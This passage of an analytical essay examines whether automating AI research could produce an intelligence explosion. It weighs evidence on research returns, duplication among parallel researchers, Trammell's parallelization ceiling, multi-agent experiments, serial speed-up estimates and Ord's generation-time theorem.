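Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to the same US data and found a different problem. Research input and productivity both rose so smoothly that the 66 yearly observations contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent ones would. The data could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers had no effect. If λ is assumed to be above zero, the median estimate of *r* is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.06. That estimate is fairly precise, but it depends on the assumption that researchers drove productivity growth, which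 the data only weakly support.

### Patents and disruptive papers

Bloom and colleagues infer the flow of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth can look like a shortage of ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) try to separate these explanations by studying how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. They linked patents to Census Bureau records of all private US firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

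Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose over the period, as did highly cited and "breakthrough" patents per dollar. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on R&D received about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s about 4.8% more. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker stayed fairly steady. Growth from other sources weakened, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues mention changes in regulation, changes in market structure, and fewer benefits from other firms' ideas among the possible influences on growth.

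Their results also suggest that the answer depends on which firms are studied. Patents per dollar fell when only publicly traded companies are counted. But these companies, like manufacturers, account for a shrinking share of US patents, so studies that cover only such firms miss a growing part of US innovation.

Patents are an imperfect measure too. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents capture only some of the ideas that matter, and that the others may have become harder to find. Their results also conflict less with those of Bloom and colleagues than the title suggests, because Fort and colleagues count new patents while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth. If the number of new patents per researcher stayed constant, the growth rate per researcher would still fall as the stock of patents grew. If every patent added the same amount of knowledge, a rising number per researcher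 would put β below 1, which would raise *r*. But a firm that gets less than 5% more patents for 10% more R&D seems to face a heavy duplication penalty, which lowers *r*. The estimates are not causal, and they are consistent with *r* above or below 1.

Another dispute concerns whether research has become less disruptive. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. A paper scores high on their disruption index when later work cites it without also citing the earlier papers it built on, a sign that it has replaced them. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) replied that the database lists no references for many older papers, often because the records are incomplete. Such papers automatically receive the highest score, and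 they become rarer over time. Holst and colleagues attribute most of the decline to this error. Park and colleagues maintain that a decline remains when they account for these records.

Even if Park and colleagues are right, the index does not give a value for *r*. It measures how later researchers cite a paper, which can change even if the field advances at the same speed. Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant, so the average fell partly because the number of other papers grew.

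### Does the record make an explosion unlikely?

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argues that exponentially growing effort in science has produced only linear progress. He regards science as already a self-improving system, since discoveries provide knowledge and tools for further discoveries, and so he expects self-improving AI to advance linearly as well.

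Whether progress is linear depends on the unit. Counted in doublings, progress in chips was also linear, at one doubling every two years, and it took exponentially growing effort, yet its *r* was about 5. Chollet's pattern would imply a low *r* only if progress were linear in the quantity that determines the size of the research workforce. Science also never supplied its own researchers, as automated AI research might. Discoveries made scientists more productive, but a doubling of knowledge did not produce twice as many scientists.

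In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad relies more directly on the productivity data, arguing that research productivity eventually falls in most fields. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He cites the 18-fold fall for chips as evidence that productivity will also fall in AI research. He adds that even a small decline becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

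Chips are a poor example for this argument because they have the lowest β of the fields where Bloom and colleagues report rising difficulty. Thorstad is right that difficulty compounds, but in a feedback loop the workforce compounds too. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density rose more than a millionfold, while the research needed to sustain its growth rose 18-fold. If the workforce had grown as much as density did, it would have had far more researchers than it needed to keep up the pace.

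Thorstad considers whether AI researchers might escape the decline. He grants that part of it may come from the growing amount that people must learn before they can contribute, which AI systems would handle better. But he thinks the main cause lies in the problems themselves, whoever works on them. This reply supports a β above zero, which the standard model of an intelligence explosion already includes. To show that progress would slow down, he would need a β larger than λ.

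Thorstad also argues that faster computers have not made AI proportionally more intelligent. For example, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings. This comparison also depends on the unit. For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues treat about 100 rating points as equivalent to a doubling of efficiency, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in efficiency. Efficiency is the relevant measure if the aim is to run more researchers of a given skill. Thorstad's objection has more force against forecasts that depend on each generation being far more intelligent than the last. Those forecasts are his main target, since he is arguing against a sustained explosion that leaves AI systems orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

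The values of *r* in the table of fields give sceptics a better argument than the fall in productivity does. Only chips are clearly above 1. Firms are close to 1, depending on the measure, while the whole economy and research on crop seeds are far below it. If AI research were a typical field, we would expect its *r* to be below 1 too. But the table covers few fields, and they differ greatly. Chip density grew by 35% a year, while the yields of these crops grew by around 1%. AI software's speed of progress is much closer to that of chips than that of crops, although research effort on AI software has also grown unusually fast.

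## How much does adding researchers in parallel help?

Bloom and colleagues assumed in their main results that twice as many researchers do twice as much research (λ = 1). This assumption barely affects their estimates of *r*, but the value of λ greatly affects how much faster a company would progress if it went from thousands of human researchers to millions of automated ones. A single exponent may not be able to describe such a large increase.

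### Duplication, coordination and waiting

Suppose a field has 1,000 equally promising ideas, and each researcher picks one at random to test. With 100 researchers, a few pick the same idea and the group tests about 95 different ones. With 1,000 researchers it tests about 630, and with 10,000 it tests nearly all of them. The first tenfold increase in staff multiplies the number of ideas tested by 6.6, and the second by only 1.6. A third would add almost nothing until someone came up with new ideas.

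Researchers can avoid this waste by agreeing on who tests what, but reaching agreement takes time. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and 1,000 people form almost 500,000. Organisations cope by adding managers and written reports, so most people get only late summaries of what others have found. Dividing up the work also requires a list of ideas worth testing, and drawing up that list is often the hardest part of research.

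Some work can't be divided at all, because one step needs the result of another. If a tenth of a project consists of such steps, the project can never go more than ten times as fast, even with unlimited staff for the other nine tenths. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Its effect differs from that of a constant duplication penalty:

| Increase in researchers | Pace at λ = 0.75 | Pace at λ = 0.5 | Pace if a tenth of the work is sequential |
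|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 32 times | 10 times | 9 times |
| 10,000-fold | 1,000 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 1,000,000-fold | 32,000 times | 1,000 times | 10 times |

Assuming a λ of 0.5 gives almost the same speedup as assuming that a tenth of the work must be done sequentially when there are a hundred times as many researchers, but the two predictions differ by a factor of a hundred when there are a million times as many. Even a good estimate of λ from a field that grew slowly could therefore be badly wrong for a sudden jump to millions of researchers.

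### How weak is the evidence on λ?

Published estimates of λ range from zero, which Erdil and colleagues could not rule out for the US economy, to 1.40, which Chan and colleagues use. Fort and colleagues' patent data would put λ near 0.5 if patents were a good measure of ideas.

The estimates vary so much partly because research effort usually grows smoothly. When it does, a heavy duplication penalty with slowly rising difficulty produces the same pattern of progress as a light penalty with steeply rising difficulty. To tell them apart, economists would need to find a field whose workforce suddenly multiplied and measure its rate of progress before the remaining problems became harder.

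Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a λ of 0.6 and assumes that research labour accounts for half of software progress and compute for experiments accounts for the other half. On these assumptions, thirty times as many researchers would make progress 2.8 times as fast. If each researcher instead thought thirty times as fast, progress would be 5.5 times as fast. Across the range of values Forethought considers, thirty times as many researchers would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 to 7.7. The paper describes its inputs as partly guesswork.

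### Large teams, crowded fields and simultaneous discoveries

Studies of human research teams provide indirect evidence. *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Small teams more often produced work that displaced what came before, while large teams more often extended recent, popular work. The difference also appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it doesn't just reflect who joins which kind of team.

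Their measure is related to the disruption index that Holst and colleagues criticised. Older papers tend to have smaller teams and more missing references, which could exaggerate the pattern. The study also concerns people working together on one product. A million automated researchers could work as 200,000 teams of five, so a finding about team size does not show that a large workforce would be uncreative.

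The size of the whole field is more relevant to such a workforce. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers a year, citations concentrated on papers that were already famous, and new papers were less likely to become widely known. Chu and Evans argue that overwhelmed readers fall back on familiar work. AI systems can read much more than people, which might weaken this effect. Citations also measure attention more directly than progress, and a field can advance while its members keep citing the same classics.

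Researchers duplicate each other's work even when there are few of them. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently, such as calculus and the theory of natural selection. One explanation is that earlier work makes a discovery possible, and several people then make it at about the same time. If so, adding researchers would mostly increase the number of people who make the same discovery. But the list leaves out discoveries that only one person made, so it can't show how common duplication is.

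Competition makes duplication worse. *Parallel Research, Multiple Intellectual Property Right Protection Instruments* (Bulut and Moschini, 2005) cites a finding from research on patent races that competing firms choose projects more alike than would be best for society. A company that assigned projects to all its automated researchers could avoid duplication internally, but rival AI companies would still repeat one another's work.

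Some overlap is worthwhile, however. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a study for the US Air Force, models when to run several competing projects with the same goal. Parallel projects are most worthwhile in the early, cheap stages of development and when the technical advance sought is large. For example, if each approach independently has a 20% chance of success, five approaches give a 67% chance that at least one succeeds, and twenty give 99%.

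### Trammell's ceiling on useful researchers

Under the Jones equation with any λ above zero, a large enough workforce can make progress arbitrarily fast. The economist Phil Trammell considers this implausible and proposes an alternative in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. He explains the idea in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) with the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once, so the factory could make use of more engineers.

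The simulator is an example of parallelization technology, the tools and organisation that let many researchers work usefully at the same time. In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research input or the technology needed to use it:

effective research input = the smaller of (raw research input, the input that parallelization technology can absorb)

If a company has a million automated researchers but can coordinate only 50,000, the other 950,000 add nothing until its coordination tools improve. Trammell thinks this "parallelization technology" has usually kept up with human workforces, which grew slowly. If so, we could learn little from historical data about the limit on how many researchers a company can coordinate, even if that limit became the main constraint after automation.

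The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases, which the earlier toy model can illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose each doubling of software quality takes 1.5 times as much work as the last and doubles the number of automated researchers, so *r* is 1.71. Suppose too that the company already has as many researchers as it can use.

| Parallelization technology | Growth in usable researchers per doubling of software | Successive doubling times (months) |
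|---|---|---|
| Keeps up with the workforce | 2-fold | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8, 0.6 |
| Lags behind the workforce but outpaces rising difficulty | 1.75-fold | 2, 1.7, 1.5, 1.3, 1.1 |
| Only matches rising difficulty | 1.5-fold | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |

If the ceiling keeps up, progress accelerates as in the standard model, and if it lags a little, progress accelerates more slowly. If the ceiling rises only fast enough to offset rising difficulty, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth does not keep accelerating. On a fixed stock of chips, acceleration still requires an *r* above 1, but that is no longer sufficient.

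Trammell identifies two sources of the ceiling in AI research. One is the serial depth of experiments, since some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips therefore allow more runs at once without making any of them shorter. The other is coordination, since a million researchers have to avoid overlapping plans, learn from one another's results, spread themselves across promising directions and combine what they find.

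Trammell argues that a company could not get around this by using more chips to try every possible model at once, because there are far too many. Even if each parameter of a ten-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models. Just storing them with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

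Trammell's model shows that a ceiling could matter, but he does not estimate how high it is or how fast it would rise, and he notes that hardly anyone has studied the question. He still thinks automating R&D would probably produce a technological explosion. Compressing years of AI progress into months also does not require unlimited speed. If a company could already make good use of ten million automated researchers, progress might accelerate greatly before the ceiling had any effect, but if the limit were a few thousand, most of the new workforce would be idle from the start.

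### Copies that share everything, including blind spots

Automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can begin with the same context as its colleagues and read their code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together. He adds that AI systems will presumably not leave to start competing companies.

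But the similarity that makes copies easy to coordinate also leads them to make similar mistakes. Nelson's case for parallel projects is strongest when the approaches fail independently. If twenty copies all pursue the same hunch, and it has a 20% chance of being right, their combined chance of success is still 20%. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

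*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports an example of this duplication, in which three AI agents tried to improve the same software for reading XML, a common file format. A supervising agent had proposed a different task for each, but the experimenters withheld the instructions. All three agents added the same feature, and none improved the score. Later in the same run, two agents submitted code files that were identical except for one label.

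*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that agents' written reasoning overlaps more as their number rises, and less when the group is more varied. Trammell thinks that developers could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones by training the copies differently, though he considers today's AI teams much less diverse. Copies trained differently might then need more time to explain their findings to one another, which would reduce the advantage in coordination.

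### Experiments that vary the number of agents

The most direct evidence comes from Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, who tested different numbers of agents on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build predictive models. Each agent had its own chip. The agents normally drew on a shared pool of earlier solutions, which they could improve or combine, but one group of eight started every attempt from scratch. The score shows roughly what percentage of the competition's human entrants the system outperformed:

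| Set-up | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 agents | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 agents | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 agents that share nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents achieved in three hours what one agent achieved in 24. Four times as many agents therefore worked eight times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 1.5. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that a group explores more widely and so is less likely to get stuck on a mediocre solution. But going from four agents to eight made no clear difference, given standard errors of around 3.5 points, so no single λ fits both results.

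Sharing solutions also mattered more than the number of agents in the long run. After three days, eight agents that shared nothing were barely ahead of a single agent and more than ten points behind the eight that shared.

These results are limited as evidence on λ in two ways. Each extra agent came with an extra chip, so the experiment increased compute along with labour. The scores may also understate what the last four agents added, because points are harder to gain near the top of the scale, where the remaining competitors are better.

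Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, instead compared one agent with four at the same total cost. On average, the four scored 21% higher in a programming contest and 10% higher on another optimisation problem, and they produced chip code that ran in 14% fewer cycles. Four agents did no better than one on the fourth task, which came from autoresearch, a set-up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model.

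An equal result at equal total cost still counts in favour of parallel work, because each of the four agents had a quarter of the budget, so together they could finish in roughly a quarter of the time. But a single agent is a weak baseline in this experiment, because it tends to stall long before its money runs out. As its record of past attempts grows, it reasons less and makes smaller changes.

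The four parallel agents stalled too, even when they could see one another's work. Tan and colleagues therefore erased the agents' histories, keeping only the best solution so far, and restarted them from there. In one comparison, a stalled team improved by a further 9.2% after this reset, but by only 1.4% when it carried on as before. Resetting also used less compute, because the agents no longer had to process long histories. In Trammell's terms, this is an advance in parallelization technology that required neither a better model nor more chips.

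Giving agents specialised roles can also help. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles wrote chip programs that ran with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than those of independent agents. The reduction was 1.3% to 33.9% compared with agents that shared experience but had no specialised roles. These ranges imply that sharing without roles did worse than not sharing in at least one case. Parallel work also speeds up research that needs physical equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), agents each controlled a robot and copied successful methods from one another. They found a reliable way to do a task much sooner when there were more pairs of agents and robots.

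All these groups are tiny compared with the workforce in the forecasts. They show that how well a company organises a handful of agents makes a large difference, but they provide little evidence of how much the millionth researcher would add.

### The race to train a small language model

The NanoGPT speedrun provides a longer history of people and AI systems working on one research problem. It is a public contest to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, to a set level of performance as fast as possible. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the record training time on eight chips fell from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement.

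Contributors publish the code for each record, so the next person can start from it. Many of the gains also came from outside the contest. The first 20 records mostly applied or adapted existing techniques, and only one introduced a new technique. The 36 contributors thus benefited from the parallel work of a much larger field.

The contest doesn't provide an estimate of λ, because nobody controlled how many people took part and failed attempts left no public record. Trammell's paper proposes using the contest's history in another way, by checking which improvements work without the earlier ones. People could have found those improvements at the same time, while the ones that depend on earlier improvements probably had to come in sequence.

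By March 2026, four of the records credited an AI agent alongside a human. METR rated the ideas in all four as shallow or moderate, but most recent human records were no deeper. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* reported a much larger effort on another track of the contest. Contestants on this track try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible, mainly by changing the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights. Two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990.

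The agents were good at tuning and combining known methods but struggled to find new methods. When Prime Intellect accepted only novel ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline. Although the agents came from different companies, their best recipes were very similar. Both relied on several of the same techniques, including an optimiser method by a human contributor, and Codex finished only 20 steps behind Claude Code. Two different models that draw on the same sources can duplicate each other's work almost as much as two copies of one model.

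METR (2026) asked why a company whose agent beats a human on a budget of $1,000 can't double its gains by running the agent twice. It explained this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches will find few apples left on its second run. People pick more slowly at first but can reach higher branches.

To test how quickly agents' returns fall, METR spent more than $10,000 running six of them on the speedrun. The agents were better value than people only up to a budget of between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. People need roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement, so even the best agent lost its advantage after a gain of about 1.2%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did. The number of useful runs therefore depends on how good the model is, and the best models have improved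 further since July.

Agents in commercial use have shown the same weakness. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes twelve weeks in which agents thoroughly explored what was possible within a given design, and people then changed the design. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that insight is fundamentally serial, so extra copies of an AI system do not help and only faster ones do. That seems too strong, because people with different backgrounds often have different insights into the same problem, and a larger group is more likely to include someone with the right one. The argument is more convincing for identical copies, which start from the same knowledge and tend to have the same ideas.

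### Why proof checking is easier to divide

Some intellectual work divides into parts much more easily than the search for new ideas does. One example is formalisation, which means translating an existing human proof into a language that a computer can check line by line. In 2024, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard started a public project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and contributors worked on separate pieces.

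Formalisation suits a large team because mathematicians have already broken the proof into many smaller statements, called lemmas. Once the team has stated a lemma precisely, one agent can prove it while another assumes it is true and works on a later step that depends on it. A coordinator can prevent most duplication by giving each lemma to a different agent.

Combining the results is also easy. The checking program accepts or rejects each proof, usually quickly and without an expensive experiment. An agent can then use another agent's lemma without understanding its proof. The agents still need some coordination, because they must agree on definitions and may have to change the plan if the published proof contains an error.

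In open research, nobody starts with a list of steps, as they would with the lemmas in a formalisation project. A team looking for a better way to train AI models can't assign the tenth step in advance, because that step depends on how the first nine turn out. Its test results are also noisy, and two changes that each help may not help when combined. Some AI research is closer to formalisation, such as rewriting a program to run faster while producing the same output, and large teams of agents should be most useful there.

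## How much does making researchers faster help?

Faster researchers help more than extra ones when each step of a project depends on the one before. If each of ten steps takes one person four weeks of thinking and coding, ten people need 40 weeks, the same as one person working alone, while one person who works ten times as fast needs four weeks. This advantage shrinks when researchers have to wait for experiments.

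### Speed compared with headcount

One researcher working at ten times normal speed can do the work of ten ordinary researchers by doing their tasks one after another, without needing meetings to learn what nine colleagues have found. The ten do have one advantage, because they know different things and make different mistakes.

In the Jones equation, the duplication penalty λ reduces the value of extra researchers but not of extra speed. If everyone works ten times as fast and nobody has to wait, a year of research takes about five weeks, whatever λ is. With a λ of 0.5, matching a tenfold serial speed-up would take a hundred times as many researchers.

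The choice between speed and headcount can determine whether progress accelerates. When better software halves the compute each AI researcher needs, a company could run twice as many copies, or run the same number at up to twice the speed. If it adds copies, progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which measures how quickly further progress gets harder, whereas if it adds speed, β only has to be below 1. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, each doubling of software quality would take 23% longer than the last at a company that always adds copies, but 13% less time at one that always adds speed.

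Companies probably can't turn every gain into speed, since chips usually run many slow copies more efficiently than a few fast ones. The calculation also leaves out the time researchers spend waiting.

### Waiting for experiments

A ten-week project might involve five weeks of thinking and coding and five weeks of waiting for results. Researchers who work ten times as fast would finish their own part in half a week but still wait five weeks. The project would then take 5.5 weeks, so a tenfold serial speed-up would make it only about 1.8 times as fast.

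| Share of the project spent waiting | Researchers 10 times as fast | Researchers 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 25% | 3.1 times | 3.9 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |

These figures assume that faster researchers would run the same experiments in the same order, which is probably too pessimistic. During five weeks of waiting, a researcher working at ten times normal speed has the equivalent of 50 weeks to check code for errors, reanalyse old results and work out which planned runs are unnecessary. Better preparation could reduce the number of experiments each discovery requires, but it can't replace all of them, and nobody knows how many it could replace.

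### The slow-corporations argument

We can't yet observe a company whose researchers all work 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, suggest imagining the opposite case, a company whose researchers are much slower than today's. They compare three hypothetical companies that use the same total amount of compute:

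| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading company that has hired quickly | Level of the world's 100 best |
| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

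AutomatedCorp's 50 years stand for one calendar year in which AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. The number of chips varies only to keep total compute equal, and Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore any benefit from having more time to complete a training run.

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp involves a similar increase in speed and a larger increase in headcount, so it should also raise progress at least tenfold. Greenblatt's best guess is about twentyfold. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks that SlowCorp would do almost as well as NormalCorp should expect little from automation.

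The main objection is that the two steps may not be symmetric. A project that is half waiting would take 25.5 times as long if people thought 50 times as slowly, but it would go less than twice as fast if they thought 50 times as fast. So it is consistent to believe that SlowCorp would be severely slowed and that AutomatedCorp would gain little. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where losing most of the water ruins the harvest but a hundred times more water barely improves it.

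They reply that AI research has already coped with enormous changes in the ratio of compute to researchers. Research compute grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012, when the influential image-recognition network AlexNet came out, and 2025. If compute were useful only when that ratio stayed within a narrow range, most of this growth would have been wasted.

A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* answered that the scarce input may be experiments close to the size of the largest current models. These experiments took more compute as the models grew, so their number may have risen very little. The commenter doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2. Greenblatt suggested that an automated company could aim for a smaller final model, so that it could run many experiments near that size.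 It might train that model with a thousandth of the compute it would otherwise use, a loss Greenblatt equated with a little over four years of progress in algorithms. At twenty times the normal pace, the company would make up those four years in about two and a half months. Aiming for a smaller model would not help if the abilities the company wanted to study appeared only in large ones.

Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who really are 50 times slower than people. If these aliens wondered whether becoming as fast as us would help, they would be wrong to assume that extra speed stops being useful at exactly their current speed. We have no general reason to think that our own speed is special either. But the aliens could measure how much of their research time they spend waiting. If waiting takes up half of research time at human speed, it would take up only about 2% at theirs, so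 they would have good grounds to expect large gains. Similar measurements at human companies would be better evidence than the comparison with aliens. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that experiments could settle the question but doubt that anyone could answer it reliably just by analysing how research works.

The comparison may also make SlowCorp look worse than it should. People need time to get started on a task, so they do less than a fiftieth of a year's work in a week. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for each researcher, and a company that had always worked this way would have automated many of its experiments. SlowCorp also loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp mainly gains more researchers at a level that NormalCorp already has in small numbers. All three differences make the tenfold estimate less reliable as a minimum for AutomatedCorp.

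Greenblatt and Lifland do adjust for duplication. AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff, but they assume this increase helps about as much as the fivefold increase from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. That amounts to a λ of 0.7 for the fivefold increase and 0.3 for the fiftyfold one. They also assume developers have already made the AI researchers diverse enough to find the best ideas, which today's teams of copies often fail to find.

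### Converting researcher speed into overall progress

More modest speed-ups matter sooner, and several groups have estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) defines a serial speed-up by a choice between two situations. If a company would be equally happy with its current AI tools or with no AI tools and staff who do everything four times as fast, the tools provide a fourfold serial speed-up. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then uses this formula:

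pace of AI R&D = (serial speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in compute for experiments)^0.45

R&D goes ten times as fast if both inputs rise tenfold, and 3.5 times as fast if only the researchers speed up tenfold. That is well above the 1.8 times in the example with fixed waiting, because in the formula faster researchers make better use of the same compute.

R&D also accounts for only part of AI progress. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect. To double overall progress, R&D must therefore go 2.5 times as fast:

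⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2

2.5^(1/0.55) ≈ 5.3

So researchers would have to work 5.3 times as fast. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa uses the same exponents but gets 3.5, because Kwa's figure is for doubling only the progress that comes from R&D, not the third that comes from larger training runs. Kwa says that the note's assumptions are a personal view and that others at METR disagree with them.

| Estimate | Serial speed-up needed | What doubles |
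|---|---|---|
| Kwa | About 3.5 times | AI R&D only |
| Redwood Research | About 5.3 times | Overall AI progress |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research reads it | About 8 times | Overall AI progress |
| Anthropic, by implication | About 40 times, if its "uplift" means serial speed-up | Overall AI progress |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, introduced its model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Redwood Research describes its own formula as a simplified version of this model with somewhat different constants. A result of 8 corresponds to an exponent of 0.44 on researcher speed instead of 0.55.

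The choice of exponent matters more than the difference between these models. Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the answer anywhere from 21 to 3.7. The formula expresses a judgement about how research works, and nobody has fitted it to an experiment in which a company's researchers became faster. Greenblatt proposed the formula and Kwa borrowed it, so the similarity between the two lowest figures is not independent evidence.

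Anthropic's figure is much higher. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company reported a fourfold productivity gain among its staff. It said doubling overall progress would require "uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", which implies a gain of about 40-fold. In Redwood Research's formula, this would mean an exponent of only 0.25, so even very large increases in speed would achieve little.

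But Anthropic may not have been measuring serial speed-up. Employees who report a fourfold gain might mean that their current tasks, some of which they might never have done by hand, would take four times as long without AI. Or they might mean that AI helps as much as having four times the staff. In that case, if λ is 0.5, a 40-fold gain would be equivalent to a serial speed-up of 6.3, which is between the estimates of Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project. Anthropic did not publish enough about its survey or its model to show which meaning is right.

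These estimates also cover only the contribution of faster researchers. Kwa notes that compute has been tripling every year, which by itself raises research input about 1.6-fold a year. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as fast, research input would be 5.1 times as large, but only the doubling due to faster researchers would count towards the threshold that Anthropic uses. Part of the extra input would offset rising difficulty, so progress would speed up by less than 5.1-fold.

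### How long does one round of the loop take?

The calculations so far have assumed that improvements take effect immediately. But a company has to build, train and test a new system before that system can take over any work. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of population growth and nuclear chain reactions, and shows how it limits an intelligence explosion.

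Let Tₙ be the length of round n, and let ΔAₙ be the amount that capability rises in that round. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

Capability passes every finite level within a limited time if infinitely many rounds fit into that time and their gains add up without limit. Both conditions are necessary. If only finitely many rounds fit, the total gain is finite, because each round adds a finite amount. Larger gains therefore can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. And if the gains add up to a finite sum, even infinitely many rounds can't raise capability by more than that sum.

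Two invented cases show how different this is from the usual picture of explosive growth. In the first case, every round takes three months, and capability rises tenfold in the first round, a hundredfold in the second, a thousandfold in the third, and so on. Capability reaches ten billion times its starting level after one year and 10³⁶ times after two. There is no singularity, because capability is still finite on every date.

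In the second case, each round adds only 1% of the original capability, but each takes half as long as the last: six months, three months, six weeks and so on. Infinitely many rounds fit into one year, so there is a singularity at the end of it. Yet one second before the year ends, capability is only 24% above where it began. To double it, the company would have to complete the hundredth round in about the time light takes to cross an atomic nucleus.

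No real research process could do that, and Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem is therefore mainly an argument against singularities, not against very fast progress, since the first case is far more dramatic than the second until the last instant of the year.

The theorem also changes how to interpret the standard equations. Ord writes the continuous model as dA/dt = k·Aʳ, where *r* is the exponent on A, not the returns to research effort. In this model, any *r* above 1 produces a singularity. With rounds of fixed length, no value of *r* does, but an *r* above 1 still makes growth faster than exponential.

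Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. In the case with three-month rounds, the generation time never changes, but the average doubling time falls from four weeks in the first round to about three days in the eighth, and it keeps falling towards zero. So a company that saw its doubling times shrink could not conclude that it was heading for a singularity.

### Solomonoff's chips

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop with a shrinking generation time. In Ord's account, Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who keep Moore's law going and run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes six months, and because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years.

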